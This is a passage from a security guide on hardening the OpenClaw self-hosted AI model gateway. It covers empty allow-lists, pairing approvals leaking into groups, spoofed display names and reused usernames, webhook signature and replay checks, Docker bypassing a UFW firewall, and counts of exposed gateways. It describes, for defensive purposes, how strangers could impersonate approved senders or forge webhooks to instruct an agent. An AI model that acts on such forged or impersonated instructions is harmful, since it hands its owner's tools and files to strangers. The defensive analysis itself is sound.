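The repaired function refuses everyone when the list is empty. The developers also moved the plugin's decisions about messages and reactions into shared code to keep them consistent. But the release that contained this fix had the same mistake in another plugin. In versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23, the Synology Chat plugin kept its own list, and leaving that list empty under "allowlist" let anyone through, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31998* (2026). GitLab also notes a related flaw in the Twitch plugin. If a separate setting for permitted roles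 was empty, any Twitch user who could mention the bot could reach the agent, even when the owner had filled in allowFrom.

Any access list that is empty or missing must refuse all senders, and an owner who wants to admit everyone must state it explicitly. An empty list can mean either that the owner has not set any restrictions or that they have admitted nobody, and the software cannot determine which. Refusing is safer because an owner who didn't intend it will notice that their own message goes unanswered and look for the reason, whereas mistakenly admitting everyone causes no visible failure until a stranger uses the assistant.

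OpenClaw now follows this rule for messages. On Telegram, it rejects a configuration that combines "allowlist" with an empty allowFrom, and if the Telegram settings are missing altogether, group messages fall back to "allowlist". But an empty channel list still leaves commands open, as OpenClaw warned in September 2026. The message check normally stops strangers before they can use commands, but in the QQ flaw it came too late. Setting commands.allowFrom avoids relying on the message check running first.

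### When a private approval opened a group

The other kind of failure involved people the owner had already approved. In OpenClaw's iMessage adapter, the group policy "allowlist" should have admitted only the senders in groupAllowFrom. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G34W-4XQQ-H79M* (2026), the adapter also admitted everyone in the database of pairing approvals. Someone the owner had approved for a private chat could therefore instruct the assistant in a group without being on the group's list. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-26328.

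Nobody could exploit this without prior approval, and OpenClaw's developers do not regard such cases as a breach between users under their trust model. In a household, a private answer posted in the wrong place is a more likely harm than a break-in.

The same error returned within two weeks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32006* (2026) reports it in BlueBubbles groups in version 2026.2.25, and OSV's *CVE-2026-31991* (2026) in Signal groups before 2026.2.26. Each adapter built its own lists, so fixing one did not fix the others. The BlueBubbles fix went further: according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25407*, the developers removed the list-building code from the individual adapters, added tests across channels and set up an automatic check that blocks future changes that mix pairing approvals into group lists.

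### Defaults in other assistants

Other self-hosted assistants have mostly arrived at the same defaults, some of them after starting from the opposite one.

| Assistant | A stranger's first private message, by default | Meaning of an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gets a pairing code | Nobody |
| Hermes Agent | Gets a pairing code; on email, no reply | Nobody |
| Claude Code channels (Telegram, Discord) | Gets a pairing code until the owner locks the list | Nobody |
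| nanobot, up to v0.1.4.post3 | Reaches the assistant | Everyone |
| nanobot, later versions | Refused | Nobody |

Hermes Agent's pairing closely resembles OpenClaw's. Its codes have eight characters from the same kind of alphabet and expire after an hour, and each platform can have up to three pending. Hermes also limits each user to one request every ten minutes and locks approvals for an hour after five failed attempts. Email is an exception because inboxes receive a lot of unrelated mail, and the bot would otherwise answer every newsletter with a code. Owners can also choose to have Hermes send a polite refusal and then ignore the sender for 24 hours.

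Hermes checks five things in order and admits a sender on the first match: a flag that admits everyone on the platform, pairing approvals, the platform's allow-list, a global allow-list, and a global flag that admits everyone. If none applies, it refuses the sender. A short allow-list therefore does not narrow access once either flag is on, and a paired guest who is deleted from the list keeps access until the owner revokes the pairing. OpenClaw's "open" policy is stricter because it still respects a list of particular numbers. According to OpenClaw's comparison of the two projects, based on Hermes's code in late August 2026, Hermes treats everyone it admits through one chat adapter as equally trusted. OpenClaw is a competitor, but under its own trust model, owners should assume much the same about a whole gateway.

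Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can receive messages from Telegram, Discord and iMessage through a preview feature called channels. Anthropic tells owners to pair their own account and then restrict access to that account, after which the plugin silently drops messages from everyone else. If a channel forwards permission prompts, any approved sender who can reply through it can also approve or deny the agent's tool use, so a guest added to ask questions may gain that power too.

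In nanobot, another self-hosted assistant, an empty sender list once admitted everyone but now admits nobody, and opening the bot to everyone requires an explicit "*". Owners should therefore check an old configuration after an update, or a new one against an old guide. The "*" protects owners only if they have to type it themselves. OpenHarness, an open-source agent program, set its remote channels to ["*"] by default, so strangers who could reach a channel could also reach the agent and its file-reading tools. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-6823* rates that default's severity 8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for BlueBubbles.

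### A configuration for one owner, one guest and one group

In this example, Maya is the owner, Tom is a guest in a private chat, and only Maya may instruct the assistant in the club's Telegram group. She first leaves dmPolicy on "pairing" so that she and Tom can read their numbers in the bot's replies. She then copies the numbers into the lists and switches the policy, so she doesn't need to approve either request. The numbers below are placeholders, and the settings cover only admission, commands and tools.

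```json5
{
  session: {
    dmScope: "per-channel-peer",  // Maya and Tom get separate conversations
  },
  commands: {
    ownerAllowFrom: ["telegram:100000001"],  // Maya: owner-only commands
    allowFrom: { telegram: ["100000001"] },  // Maya: all other commands
  },
  channels: {
    telegram: {
      enabled: true,
      dmPolicy: "allowlist",                  // no codes for strangers
      allowFrom: ["100000001", "100000002"],  // Maya and Tom, private chats
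      direct: {
        "100000002": {                        // Tom's private chat
          tools: {                            // no shell, files or other chats
            deny: ["group:runtime", "group:fs",
                   "group:sessions", "group:automation"],
          },
        },
      },
      groupPolicy: "allowlist",               // unlisted groups stay blocked
      groupAllowFrom: ["100000001"],          // only Maya, in any group
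      contextVisibility: "allowlist",         // leave out strangers' posts
      groups: {
        "-1001234567890": {                   // the club's group
          requireMention: true,
          tools: {
            deny: ["group:runtime", "group:fs",
                   "group:sessions", "group:automation"],
          },
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The tool restrictions resemble OpenClaw's published sample of hardened settings, which removes shell and file access for everybody. A calendar add-on that runs shell commands would also stop working for Tom, so Maya may have to give him one that doesn't use the shell. If her email has its own tool, she should add its name to both deny lists. Tom also loses harmless commands such as /new, which starts a fresh conversation. If that annoys him, she can add his number to commands.allowFrom and keep only her own in ownerAllowFrom.

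The groupAllowFrom line is needed even though Maya's number is already in allowFrom. Without it, OpenClaw would fall back to allowFrom for group messages, and Tom, who is also on that list, could instruct the assistant in the club's group chat.

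## Checking that a sender is the person on the list

An allow-list admits a message when a value sent with it matches an entry on the list. This protects the owner only if nobody else can supply the same value. Maya's list contains Tom's Telegram number, which Telegram assigned to his account and he cannot change. If she had entered "Tom" or his @username instead, the gateway could admit anyone using that name at the time. The Discord impostor in *Agents of Chaos* exploited this weakness by calling himself Chris.

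A message can carry Tom's number without coming from Tom. If the gateway doesn't verify that a message came from Telegram, a stranger can forge one that contains Tom's number. A thief who takes over Tom's account will also send messages with his number.

### What went wrong in the chat adapters

The best evidence on how often these checks fail comes from the study of 470 OpenClaw advisories, mentioned earlier, by Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University. They sorted the advisories by the part of the software that contained the flaw and by the stage of an attack at which an intruder could use it. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause. Researchers filed 73 advisories by 16 February 2026, 150 more by the end of that month and 247 between March and 15 April.

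The chat adapters account for 119 of the 470 advisories, second to the gateway's direct connections with 121. Their count rose the most since an earlier snapshot in February, when they accounted for 35 of 190.

The researchers attributed 13 of those 35 adapter advisories to names that users can change, and 10 to webhooks that the adapter accepted without properly verifying the sender. The other 12 involved adapters that disclosed secrets, for instance by writing Telegram bot tokens to a log, or passed injected text to the model. There is no such breakdown for the 84 adapter advisories that followed, so the proportions may be different in the full set.

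The figure of 13 is also slightly too high because it includes the iMessage flaw that let people with a private pairing approval into groups. That adapter checked the wrong list, and nobody had to change a name to get in.

### A display name on Nextcloud Talk

Nextcloud is software for running a private file and calendar server, and Talk is its chat app. Each Talk message reaches OpenClaw with two fields about the sender. The actor.id field holds the account's permanent user ID, and actor.name holds the display name, which the user can change at any time.

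Up to version 2026.2.2, OpenClaw's optional Talk plugin looked for the sender's ID on the allow-list and, if that failed, looked for their display name. If the owner had listed the account with the ID "alice", another user of the same server could change their display name to "alice" and pass the check. The function reported whether it had matched an ID or a name, so the developers evidently knew that it matched names. Suwansathit and colleagues think the developers meant this as a convenience.

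The developers fixed the flaw mostly by deleting code. They stopped passing the display name to the function and removed the second comparison. They also removed "name" from the function's possible results, so the programming tools now report an error if any remaining code expects a match by name. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists 2026.2.6 as the first fixed version. The flaw did not affect the core program, and an attacker normally needed an account on the owner's Nextcloud server, so a family running its own server was in less danger than the rating suggests.

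Two months later the same plugin had a similar problem with rooms. According to the GitLab Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk room allowlist matched colliding room names* (2026), the room allowlist compared names, which two rooms can share, instead of the unique token Talk gives each room.

OpenClaw's *Nextcloud Talk* now describes sender lists that accept only user IDs and ignore display names. The plugin also checks the account type, so a guest who appears as "guests/alice" does not match the entry "alice", which stands for a registered user.

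### A username on Telegram

A Telegram account has a permanent number and, if the user wants one, a public @username. A username is not a safe entry for an access list because, although only one account can hold it at a time, its owner can give it up and somebody else can then claim it.

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter used to check the sender's numeric ID first and then the username, ignoring capitalization and accepting the name with or without the "@". If Maya had listed "@alice" for a friend who later dropped that username, the next person to claim it would have gained the friend's access without any change on Maya's side. The project's automated tests included one confirming that the adapter let group members in by username. After the fix, the developers kept the test, reversed the expected result and renamed it to reflect the numeric ID requirement.

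The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) lists version 2026.2.14 as the fix and rates the flaw 6.9, on the same scale as the 9.3 for Nextcloud Talk. The lower score makes sense because an attacker on Telegram had to wait for a listed username to become free, while a Nextcloud user could change a display name at once.

Simply removing username matching would have locked out every sender listed by username, so the developers also added a warning to OpenClaw's security audit and a repair step to the command "openclaw doctor --fix". The repair step looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's number. It needs a working bot token and doesn't always succeed.

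The repair can put the wrong person on the list, because Telegram can only report who holds a username now. If the friend gave up "@alice" before the owner ran the repair, the tool could write the new holder's number into the list, and nothing in the entry would show the mistake. The owner should ask each person for their number and compare it with the repaired entry.

Owners also have a reason to reread the whole list after an automatic change. Another Telegram migration copied the senders trusted by the default bot account to all the owner's other bot accounts, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *Telegram legacy allowFrom migration fans default-account trust into all named accounts* (2026). Version 2026.3.31 fixed the bug.

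### Why separate adapters made the same mistake

The Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters have separate code for different platforms, yet both accepted a name where they needed an ID. Suwansathit and colleagues found related flaws in the adapters for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord and Matrix, among others. They trace the flaws to the way the project grew. Each adapter had its own code for identifying senders, and each developer had to choose which field to compare. The platforms document which fields can change, but a readable name is easier for an owner to type into a settings file. Testing didn't catch the problem, because a test that checks whether a listed name gets in will pass.

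One proposal is to make every adapter identify senders with a single shared function. A second shared component would verify webhooks, and each platform's version of it would have to pass the same tests. Reviewers would then check one piece of code instead of fifteen, and a new adapter couldn't introduce its own way of matching names.

Their claim that the shared identity function would have prevented all 13 flaws goes too far. The function would not have stopped the iMessage adapter from consulting the pairing approvals. Each adapter's developer would also still have to specify which field holds the stable ID, and could pick the wrong one. A mistake in shared code can also affect every adapter that uses it. The BlueBubbles plugin admitted everyone when its list was empty because it relied on a shared function that treated an empty list as permission. Even so, a single fix to a shared function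 reaches every adapter that uses it, which is a large advantage over finding the same flaw platform by platform.

Several OpenClaw adapters no longer match senders by name unless the owner turns on a setting called dangerouslyAllowNameMatching. OpenClaw lists the setting for Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, IRC, Mattermost, Synology Chat and personal accounts on Zalo, a Vietnamese chat app.

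| Platform | Put this on the list | Do not rely on this | Does OpenClaw match names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | @username, display name, phone number | No |
| Nextcloud Talk | User ID | Display name | No |
| Discord | Numeric user ID | Username, display name | Only if the owner allows it |
| Slack | User ID, such as U2CERLKJA | Username, display name | Only if the owner allows it |
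| Google Chat | "users/" followed by the account's ID | Email address, display name | Only if the owner allows it |
| Email | Nothing in the message is enough | From address, display name | – |
| Text message or phone call | Nothing in the message or call is enough | Sender's or caller's number | – |

According to GitLab, the Google Chat adapter accepted a sender's email address as well as the permanent ID. An address belongs to one person at a time but may still be a poor identifier, because a company can give a former employee's address to a new employee, who would then match the old entry.

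### Email, texts and phone calls

The sender's program fills in the From line of an email, and the basic email protocol doesn't check it. Three additional standards help the receiving mail server check it. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the domain's mail system adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC checks that at least one of these matches the domain in the From line and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail. An email that passes came from a server that the domain's owner had authorised, but someone who stole the sender's password may have written it. Some owners don't ask receivers to reject failures, so a forged message may still reach the inbox.

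The number shown on an incoming call comes from the phone company or internet service that started the call, and some services let customers enter a number they don't own. Phone companies in the United States and Canada can sign calls using STIR/SHAKEN. The company that started the call states in the signature how confident it is that the caller may use the number, but some calls lose the signature on the way. The sender shown on a text message can also be false.

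A genuine number may also belong to the wrong person. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, then makes and receives calls and texts as the victim. Phone companies also reassign numbers that customers have given up. Both put chat accounts at risk, because WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram register accounts by phone number and may text the login code to it. Someone who takes over a Telegram account also gets its permanent user ID, so the allow-list can't detect the change. Everyone on Maya's list should set the extra password or PIN that these apps offer, and she should take anyone who loses their phone off the list until they have recovered their account.

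According to GitLab, OpenClaw's optional phone-call plugin had a flaw that let unapproved or anonymous callers reach the agent even when the owner had set the policy to "allowlist" or "pairing". The updated plugin checks the caller's number against the approved ones as intended, but a caller can still get past that check with a false caller ID.

For these reasons, an assistant that has a shell or access to private files should not take instructions by email, text or call. Maya's assistant can still read her email and summarise it. If she wants to give it instructions while she is out, her Telegram account is a better choice than a phone number, which anyone can fake.

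### How a webhook signature works

Anyone who calls a webhook can claim to be the platform, so the gateway has to verify the caller before it checks the sender. GitLab describes how OpenClaw's Telegram webhook mode could be exploited if the owner had not set a webhook secret. A stranger who could reach the address could send an invented message with any user ID in it, including the owner's, and the allow-list check would accept it even though it compared the correct field. Webhook mode is off by default.

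Telegram includes the secret itself with each delivery. Many other platforms use it to compute a signature instead, often by a method called HMAC. An HMAC is a short code calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can recalculate it, but without the key it is not practical to find the right code for a new or altered message. Slack publishes its procedure in full:

1. Slack creates a signing secret for the owner's app, and the owner copies it into the receiving program's settings.
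2. For every delivery, Slack joins a version label, the current time and the body of the request. It calculates an HMAC of the result with the secret and sends the code and the time in the request's headers.
3. The receiving program compares the time with its own clock and ignores the request if they differ by more than five minutes.
4. It then makes the same calculation on the body exactly as it arrived, since even a changed space would produce a different code.
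5. It accepts the request only if the two codes are equal. Slack recommends a comparison function made for this purpose, because an ordinary one may stop at the first wrong character, and the time it takes could help an attacker guess the code.

In Slack's current version, the calculation is

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, "v0:" + time + ":" + body).

The signature is calculated partly from the time of the request, to limit replays. In a replay, an attacker records a genuine request and sends it again, for example to repeat a money transfer. The copy carries the old time, which the attacker cannot change without invalidating the signature, so the receiving program can reject it once it is more than five minutes old. A copy sent within five minutes would still pass, so the program should also remember the requests it has handled.

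A request with a valid signature can still contain fields that are poor identifiers. Slack's sample request contains both a user ID, U2CERLKJA, and the username "roadrunner". The signature shows that Slack sent both, but the allow-list should use the ID.

Twilio and Telnyx, the two phone services that OpenClaw's call plugin supports in these advisories, sign webhooks differently. According to Twilio's *Secure webhooks*, Twilio signs the webhook's address and all the request's parameters using HMAC-SHA1, with the customer's account token as the key. The parameters include the caller's number, so the gateway can tell that Twilio reported that number, though the caller may not own it. Twilio lists no separate timestamp among the signed data, so the receiving program must detect replays some other way. Telnyx uses Ed25519. It signs with a private key and the customer verifies the signature with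 a public key, so someone who copies the public key from the owner's settings can't forge a request. Telnyx also sends a timestamp, and its Ruby library accepts a difference of up to five minutes from the current time.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend validating webhooks with HMAC-SHA256. This works for Slack and Nextcloud Talk but would reject every genuine request from Twilio or Telnyx, so a shared verification component would need a separate method for each platform.

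### How the Twilio and Telnyx checks failed

Twilio's signature depends on the address that Twilio called. A genuine request can therefore fail the signature check when a developer uses ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private computer a temporary public address. Twilio signs the public address, but the gateway receives the request through a local program, so it may see a local address and compute a different signature.

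OpenClaw's call plugin had an option for this situation that made the plugin accept such requests without a valid signature. With the option on, anybody who found the public address could send forged call events. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and the effect of forged events on the system's data and availability as low. The plugin and the option were both off by default. Since version 2026.2.14, the option only lets the gateway work out the public address from the forwarded request, and the gateway still checks the signature. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the old documentation called the bypass "less secure", which suggested a weaker check when there was none.

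When the owner had not set a Telnyx public key, the plugin could not verify signatures and accepted unsigned requests. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw is Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allows Unauthenticated Requests* (2026) rates this as high severity when outsiders could reach the webhook. Version 2026.2.14 refuses Telnyx requests unless the owner has set the key. Owners can still skip verification for local development, and the gateway prints a warning at startup if they do.

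The mistake is similar to the one with empty allow-lists that admitted everyone. Other assistants leave the same choice to the owner. ZeroClaw, another self-hosted assistant, verifies Nextcloud Talk signatures only if the owner has configured a secret, though its documentation strongly recommends setting one.

OpenClaw's protection against replayed requests also had gaps. It recognised repeated Twilio requests by a header that Twilio's signature does not cover, so an attacker could change the header to make a recorded request look new. The GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026) reports the fix. With Telnyx, an attacker could make a recorded request look new by writing its signature in a slightly different form, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *Telnyx Webhook Replay Detection Bypass via Base64 Signature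 Re-encoding* (2026). In both cases the attacker could alter the value OpenClaw used to recognise a repeat, so identifiers for requests, like those for people, need to be values the sender cannot change.

### A test from a second account

An owner can test the sender check with a second account on the same chat app, such as a friend's. The account must not be on any list or have a pairing approval, and the friend should know what the test is for.

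Before testing, Maya looks through her settings for Telegram entries that are not numbers and for dangerouslyAllowNameMatching, because a test could easily miss both. An old username on the list does no harm until somebody else claims it, and a test would reveal the problem only if it used that exact name. She also messages the bot from her own account. If it doesn't answer her, its failure to answer a stranger doesn't show that the list is working.

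The friend then changes the second account's display name and photo to match Maya's and tries the following. All the requests should be harmless, in case one works.

| Action from the second account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ask the bot for today's date in a private chat | No reply under "allowlist"; a pairing code and no answer under "pairing" |
| Send a slash command such as /new in the same chat | No reply |
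| Mention the bot in the club's group and ask for the date | No reply |
| Press a button under one of the bot's messages in the group, if there is one | Nothing happens |

Button presses need their own test because they reach the gateway by a different path from typed messages. *Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (GitLab Advisory Database, July 2026) reported that some button presses on Telegram could bypass the list of people allowed to use commands.

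Under "pairing", Maya should not approve the code. She can compare the user ID in the bot's reply with the ID in the request on her control page. OpenClaw takes both IDs from the incoming message, so they should match each other and differ from her own. That result confirms that the gateway can tell apart two accounts with the same name and photo. She then dismisses the request, and the friend restores the old name.

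If the bot answers a question from the second account, Maya should stop the gateway and check the policy, the lists and the pairing approvals before she uses it again. No reply is good evidence that the message didn't reach the model, but the gateway may still have processed it. Because of one flaw, OpenClaw downloaded files from unauthorised Telegram senders and saved them to disk before it finished checking the sender, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *Unauthorized Telegram Senders Trigger Media Download and Disk Write Before Access Check* (2026).

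The test doesn't cover forged webhooks either, since the second account's messages arrive through the real platform. Owners who use webhooks should check separately that they have set the platform's secret or public key and have not turned on an option that skips verification. The test is worth repeating for each chat app and after each update, because a flaw fixed in one adapter has often remained in another.

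## Keeping the gateway off the public internet

An allow-list of senders does not restrict direct connections to the gateway. The address where the gateway listens, and any router or firewall in front of it, determine whether a stranger can attempt one. If nobody outside can reach the port, a leaked token or a flaw in the login code is much harder to exploit.

### Where the gateway listens

A computer usually has several network addresses at once, and a server program accepts connections only on the addresses it listens on. OpenClaw's gateway.bind setting selects them:

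| Listening address | Who can reach the gateway | Value of gateway.bind |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 (loopback) | Programs on the same machine | "loopback", the default on an ordinary machine |
| One home-network address, such as 192.168.1.20 | Devices on the home network | "custom", with the address |
| An address on a private network such as Tailscale | Devices that the owner has joined to that network | "tailnet" |
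| 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's addresses | Anyone who can reach any of those addresses | "lan"; also the default inside a container |

The name "lan", short for local area network, can mislead owners. A home router normally discards connections that start on the internet, so at home the setting mostly limits access to the local network. A rented server usually has its own public address, so the same setting there opens the gateway to everyone. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study of exposed gateways for the security company Bitsight, found that rented cloud servers were the most common case. He thinks many owners want to reach the assistant from anywhere and choose the easiest option that allows it.

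An ordinary OpenClaw installation listens locally by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys, already described this at the end of January 2026. Some reports wrongly blamed the defaults of ordinary installations for the problem, including HEAL Security's summary of research by the security company SecurityScorecard, which attributes it to a default that listens on 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw does use that default in a container, but this alone doesn't put the gateway on the internet, because the standalone image publishes no port on the host machine. Other containers on the same network can still connect to the gateway.

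Before the project took the name OpenClaw, owners could run the gateway without authentication. The gateway now refuses to start on any network interface beyond loopback without a token, a password or a proxy that checks logins. This rule does not make a gateway private, and an earlier version accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz set it as the token. The current version rejects blank tokens and the examples printed in guides, but the security audit only warns about short tokens.

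The gateway may also announce itself on the home network so the owner's other devices can find it. On a Mac this starts automatically, and on other systems the owner has to turn it on. By default the announcement leaves out sensitive details. The "full" mode adds the port for remote logins and the program's location on disk, which usually contains the owner's username. An owner who doesn't need the announcement can set discovery.mdns.mode to "off".

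### Reaching the assistant from elsewhere

The following methods are for opening the control page from another device or connecting a phone or laptop to the gateway. An owner who only wants to chat with the assistant while travelling doesn't need them, because Telegram and similar apps already carry the messages.

| Method | Who can connect | What the owner sets up | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
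| SSH tunnel | Anyone with an SSH login on the gateway's machine | Gateway on loopback; SSH on both machines | Opens no port beyond the one SSH already uses |
| Tailscale Serve | Devices in the owner's private network | Gateway on loopback; Tailscale on each device; Serve switched on | Works in a phone's browser, over an encrypted connection |
| Private-network address | Every device on that network that the firewall permits | "tailnet" or "custom"; a token; a firewall rule listing permitted devices | Apps connect directly, with no forwarding program |
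| Reverse proxy with login | Anyone can reach the login page; only listed users get past it | A proxy that checks users; its address and its users in the gateway's settings; a firewall that blocks every other route | Visitors install nothing, and each person has a separate login |
| Open port | Anyone on the internet can reach the gateway itself | "lan"; a token; an open port in the firewall | Quick to set up |

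OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* advises owners to choose the narrowest method that does the job, and lists the SSH tunnel for personal use and maintenance. SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection, and most people who rent a server already use it. To reach a gateway on her server, Maya would run this on her laptop:

```
ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 maya@server.example
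```

While the command runs, anything she sends to port 18789 on the laptop travels through SSH and comes out on the server's loopback address. Opening http://127.0.0.1:18789 in the laptop's browser loads the server's control page. She has to start the tunnel each time, which is awkward on a phone. Anyone else with an SSH login on that server can also reach the port.

Tailscale links a person's devices into an encrypted private network, called a tailnet, wherever they are. Its Serve feature receives requests from the tailnet and forwards them to the gateway, which can stay on loopback. By default, the control page then accepts the user's Tailscale identity in place of the gateway's token, so owners should think carefully before adding other people's devices to their tailnet. Setting gateway.auth.allowTailscale to false restores the token requirement. Tailscale's Funnel feature publishes a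 service to the whole internet, so an owner who confuses it with Serve can expose the gateway publicly by mistake.

OpenClaw recommends Serve over having the gateway listen directly on the home network. That network includes guests' phones and perhaps a television that no longer gets updates. Over plain HTTP, anyone who can intercept the traffic can read the token. If Maya does use a home-network address, her firewall should admit only her own devices, and her router must not forward the port.

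A reverse proxy with login suits an organisation whose staff already sign in through one system. It takes the most care to set up, because the gateway relies on the proxy to identify who is connecting. The proxy passes the user's name in a header and must overwrite any such header the visitor sent, or visitors could claim to be anyone. A firewall must also stop visitors from bypassing the proxy. Censys mentions a related option, Cloudflare Tunnel, in which a program on the owner's machine opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which forwards visitors' requests over it. The machine needs no open port, but without a login in front, anyone on the internet can reach the gateway through the tunnel's web address.

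If the gateway's port is open to the internet, only the gateway's own code keeps strangers from reaching the assistant. In the study by Suwansathit and colleagues, that code had more advisories than any other part of OpenClaw. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy gateway on port 18789 who recorded the first probes within minutes. The more capable visitors ignored the AI and tried to bypass the login or downgrade the connection to an older, flawed version. OpenClaw advises against forwarding the port and says that anyone who must allow public access should put a proxy with login in front of the gateway.

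For Maya, Tailscale Serve on her phone and an SSH tunnel for maintenance would cover everything she wants to do.

### A firewall that Docker goes around

Suppose Maya puts the football club's gateway on a rented server with the public address 203.0.113.10. She turns on UFW, a firewall program for Linux, and allows only port 22 for SSH and port 443 for the club's website. She then starts OpenClaw in a Docker container with the option "-p 18789:18789", which publishes the container's port 18789 on the same port of the server. UFW's status report lists only ports 22 and 443, so she assumes the gateway is private.

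To check, she uses the port scanner nmap on her laptop at home to try every port on the server:

```
nmap -sT -p 1-65535 --open 203.0.113.10

PORT      STATE SERVICE
22/tcp    open  ssh
443/tcp   open  https
18789/tcp open  unknown
```

The firewall is running and its settings are as she left them, yet the port is open. Linux has separate lists of rules for traffic addressed to the machine itself, called INPUT, and for traffic that the machine passes on to another one, called FORWARD. UFW puts a port rule like Maya's in the INPUT list. A stranger's connection takes this path:

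1. It arrives at the server, addressed to 203.0.113.10, port 18789.
2. Before Linux applies either list, a rule that Docker installed changes the destination to the container's internal address, for example 172.17.0.2.
3. Linux now treats the connection as traffic for another machine. It applies the FORWARD list and skips INPUT, so Maya's block never comes into play.
4. Docker's own rules in the FORWARD list accept the connection, because Maya published the port.
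5. The gateway listens on all of the container's addresses, so it answers.

The scan has to come from outside, because a test on the server itself takes a different path through the firewall rules and doesn't pass through any firewall the hosting company runs in front of the machine.

Docker leaves one list, DOCKER-USER, for the owner's rules, and Linux applies it before Docker's accepting rules. OpenClaw publishes a set of rules for it. Maya could use this shorter version, which she adds to the end of the file /etc/ufw/after.rules:

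```
*filter
:DOCKER-USER - [0:0]
# let replies to existing connections through
-A DOCKER-USER -m conntrack --ctstate ESTABLISHED,RELATED -j RETURN
# let containers open connections, for example to Telegram
-A DOCKER-USER -s 172.16.0.0/12 -j RETURN
# let Maya's own Tailscale devices in
-A DOCKER-USER -s 100.64.0.0/10 -j RETURN
# drop every other new connection to a container
-A DOCKER-USER -m conntrack --ctstate NEW -j DROP
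COMMIT
```

"RETURN" hands the connection back to Docker's normal rules, and "DROP" discards it without a reply. After running "sudo ufw reload", Maya repeats the scan, which should now list only ports 22 and 443.

This version assumes that the club's website runs directly on the server. If it ran in a container, the last rule would block it, so OpenClaw's published version also allows traffic to ports 80 and 443. Docker changes the destination before these rules apply, so their port numbers refer to the container's port, which may differ from the published one. If Docker uses the server's IPv6 addresses, they need matching rules in after6.rules. OpenClaw also warns against rules that name a network interface such as eth0, because the name varies between hosting companies and a rule with the wrong name silently does nothing.

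Maya could also have avoided the problem by publishing the port only on the server's loopback address, with "-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789", and connecting through an SSH tunnel. She should still keep the firewall rule, because it also covers containers she later starts from someone else's instructions.

Until she fixed it, strangers who found the port would have been prompted for the token. But a company scanning the internet would still have counted her server as an exposed gateway.

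### How many gateways the scans found

Several companies regularly connect to addresses across the internet and record what responds. Bitsight, Censys and SecurityScorecard have each published counts of OpenClaw gateways. SecurityScorecard opened a public dashboard in February 2026 and updates it every 15 minutes. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the first 24 hours of scanning found more than 40,000 exposed instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact number.

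Other counts come from people who searched existing scan records in Censys, Shodan or ZoomEye. CyberDesserts (2026) published the search terms along with the result in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. Simonovich (2026), a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, used Shodan, and his colleague Etay Maor searched Censys during an interview with VentureBeat. The security company Cyera gave figures from Shodan and ZoomEye in *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. Censys covered the subject again in its annual report in October, which Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) summarises.

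| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Almost 1,000 | Different instances seen in Bitsight's general scans | Cruz |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages in Censys, by page title | Censys |
| 27 January – 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different instances seen over 13 days on port 18789 | Cruz |
| February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's first result | Infosecurity Magazine |
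| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's highest figure | CyberDesserts |
| 25 February | Over 45,000 | Instances in Shodan | Simonovich |
| 24 March | Almost 500,000 | Maor's live search in Censys | VentureBeat |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances in Censys that had just answered, on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Exposed control panels, by Censys's own count | Help Net Security |
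| May | Over 65,000 | Instances in Shodan | Cyera |
| May | Over 180,000 | Instances in ZoomEye | Cyera |

The latest dated counts are from May. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* summarises an undated page that lists 605,904 instances, the highest count.

### Why the numbers disagree

Scanners recognise gateways in different ways. The crudest method is to count machines with port 18789 open, but any program can use that port. In January, breached.company found 1,091 such machines in Shodan and only 321 that returned the gateway's own identifier. The port search results included 230 services running BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". This method is far more reliable and also finds gateways on other ports, but it misses pages with a different title.

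CyberDesserts identified gateways by the pattern of their responses and estimates that the choice of method can change the count by a factor of 1,000. It says Shodan finds only a fraction of the gateways. But about six weeks later, Cyera found 65,000 in Shodan, roughly as many as CyberDesserts had found in Censys, so the search terms probably matter more than the choice of scanner.

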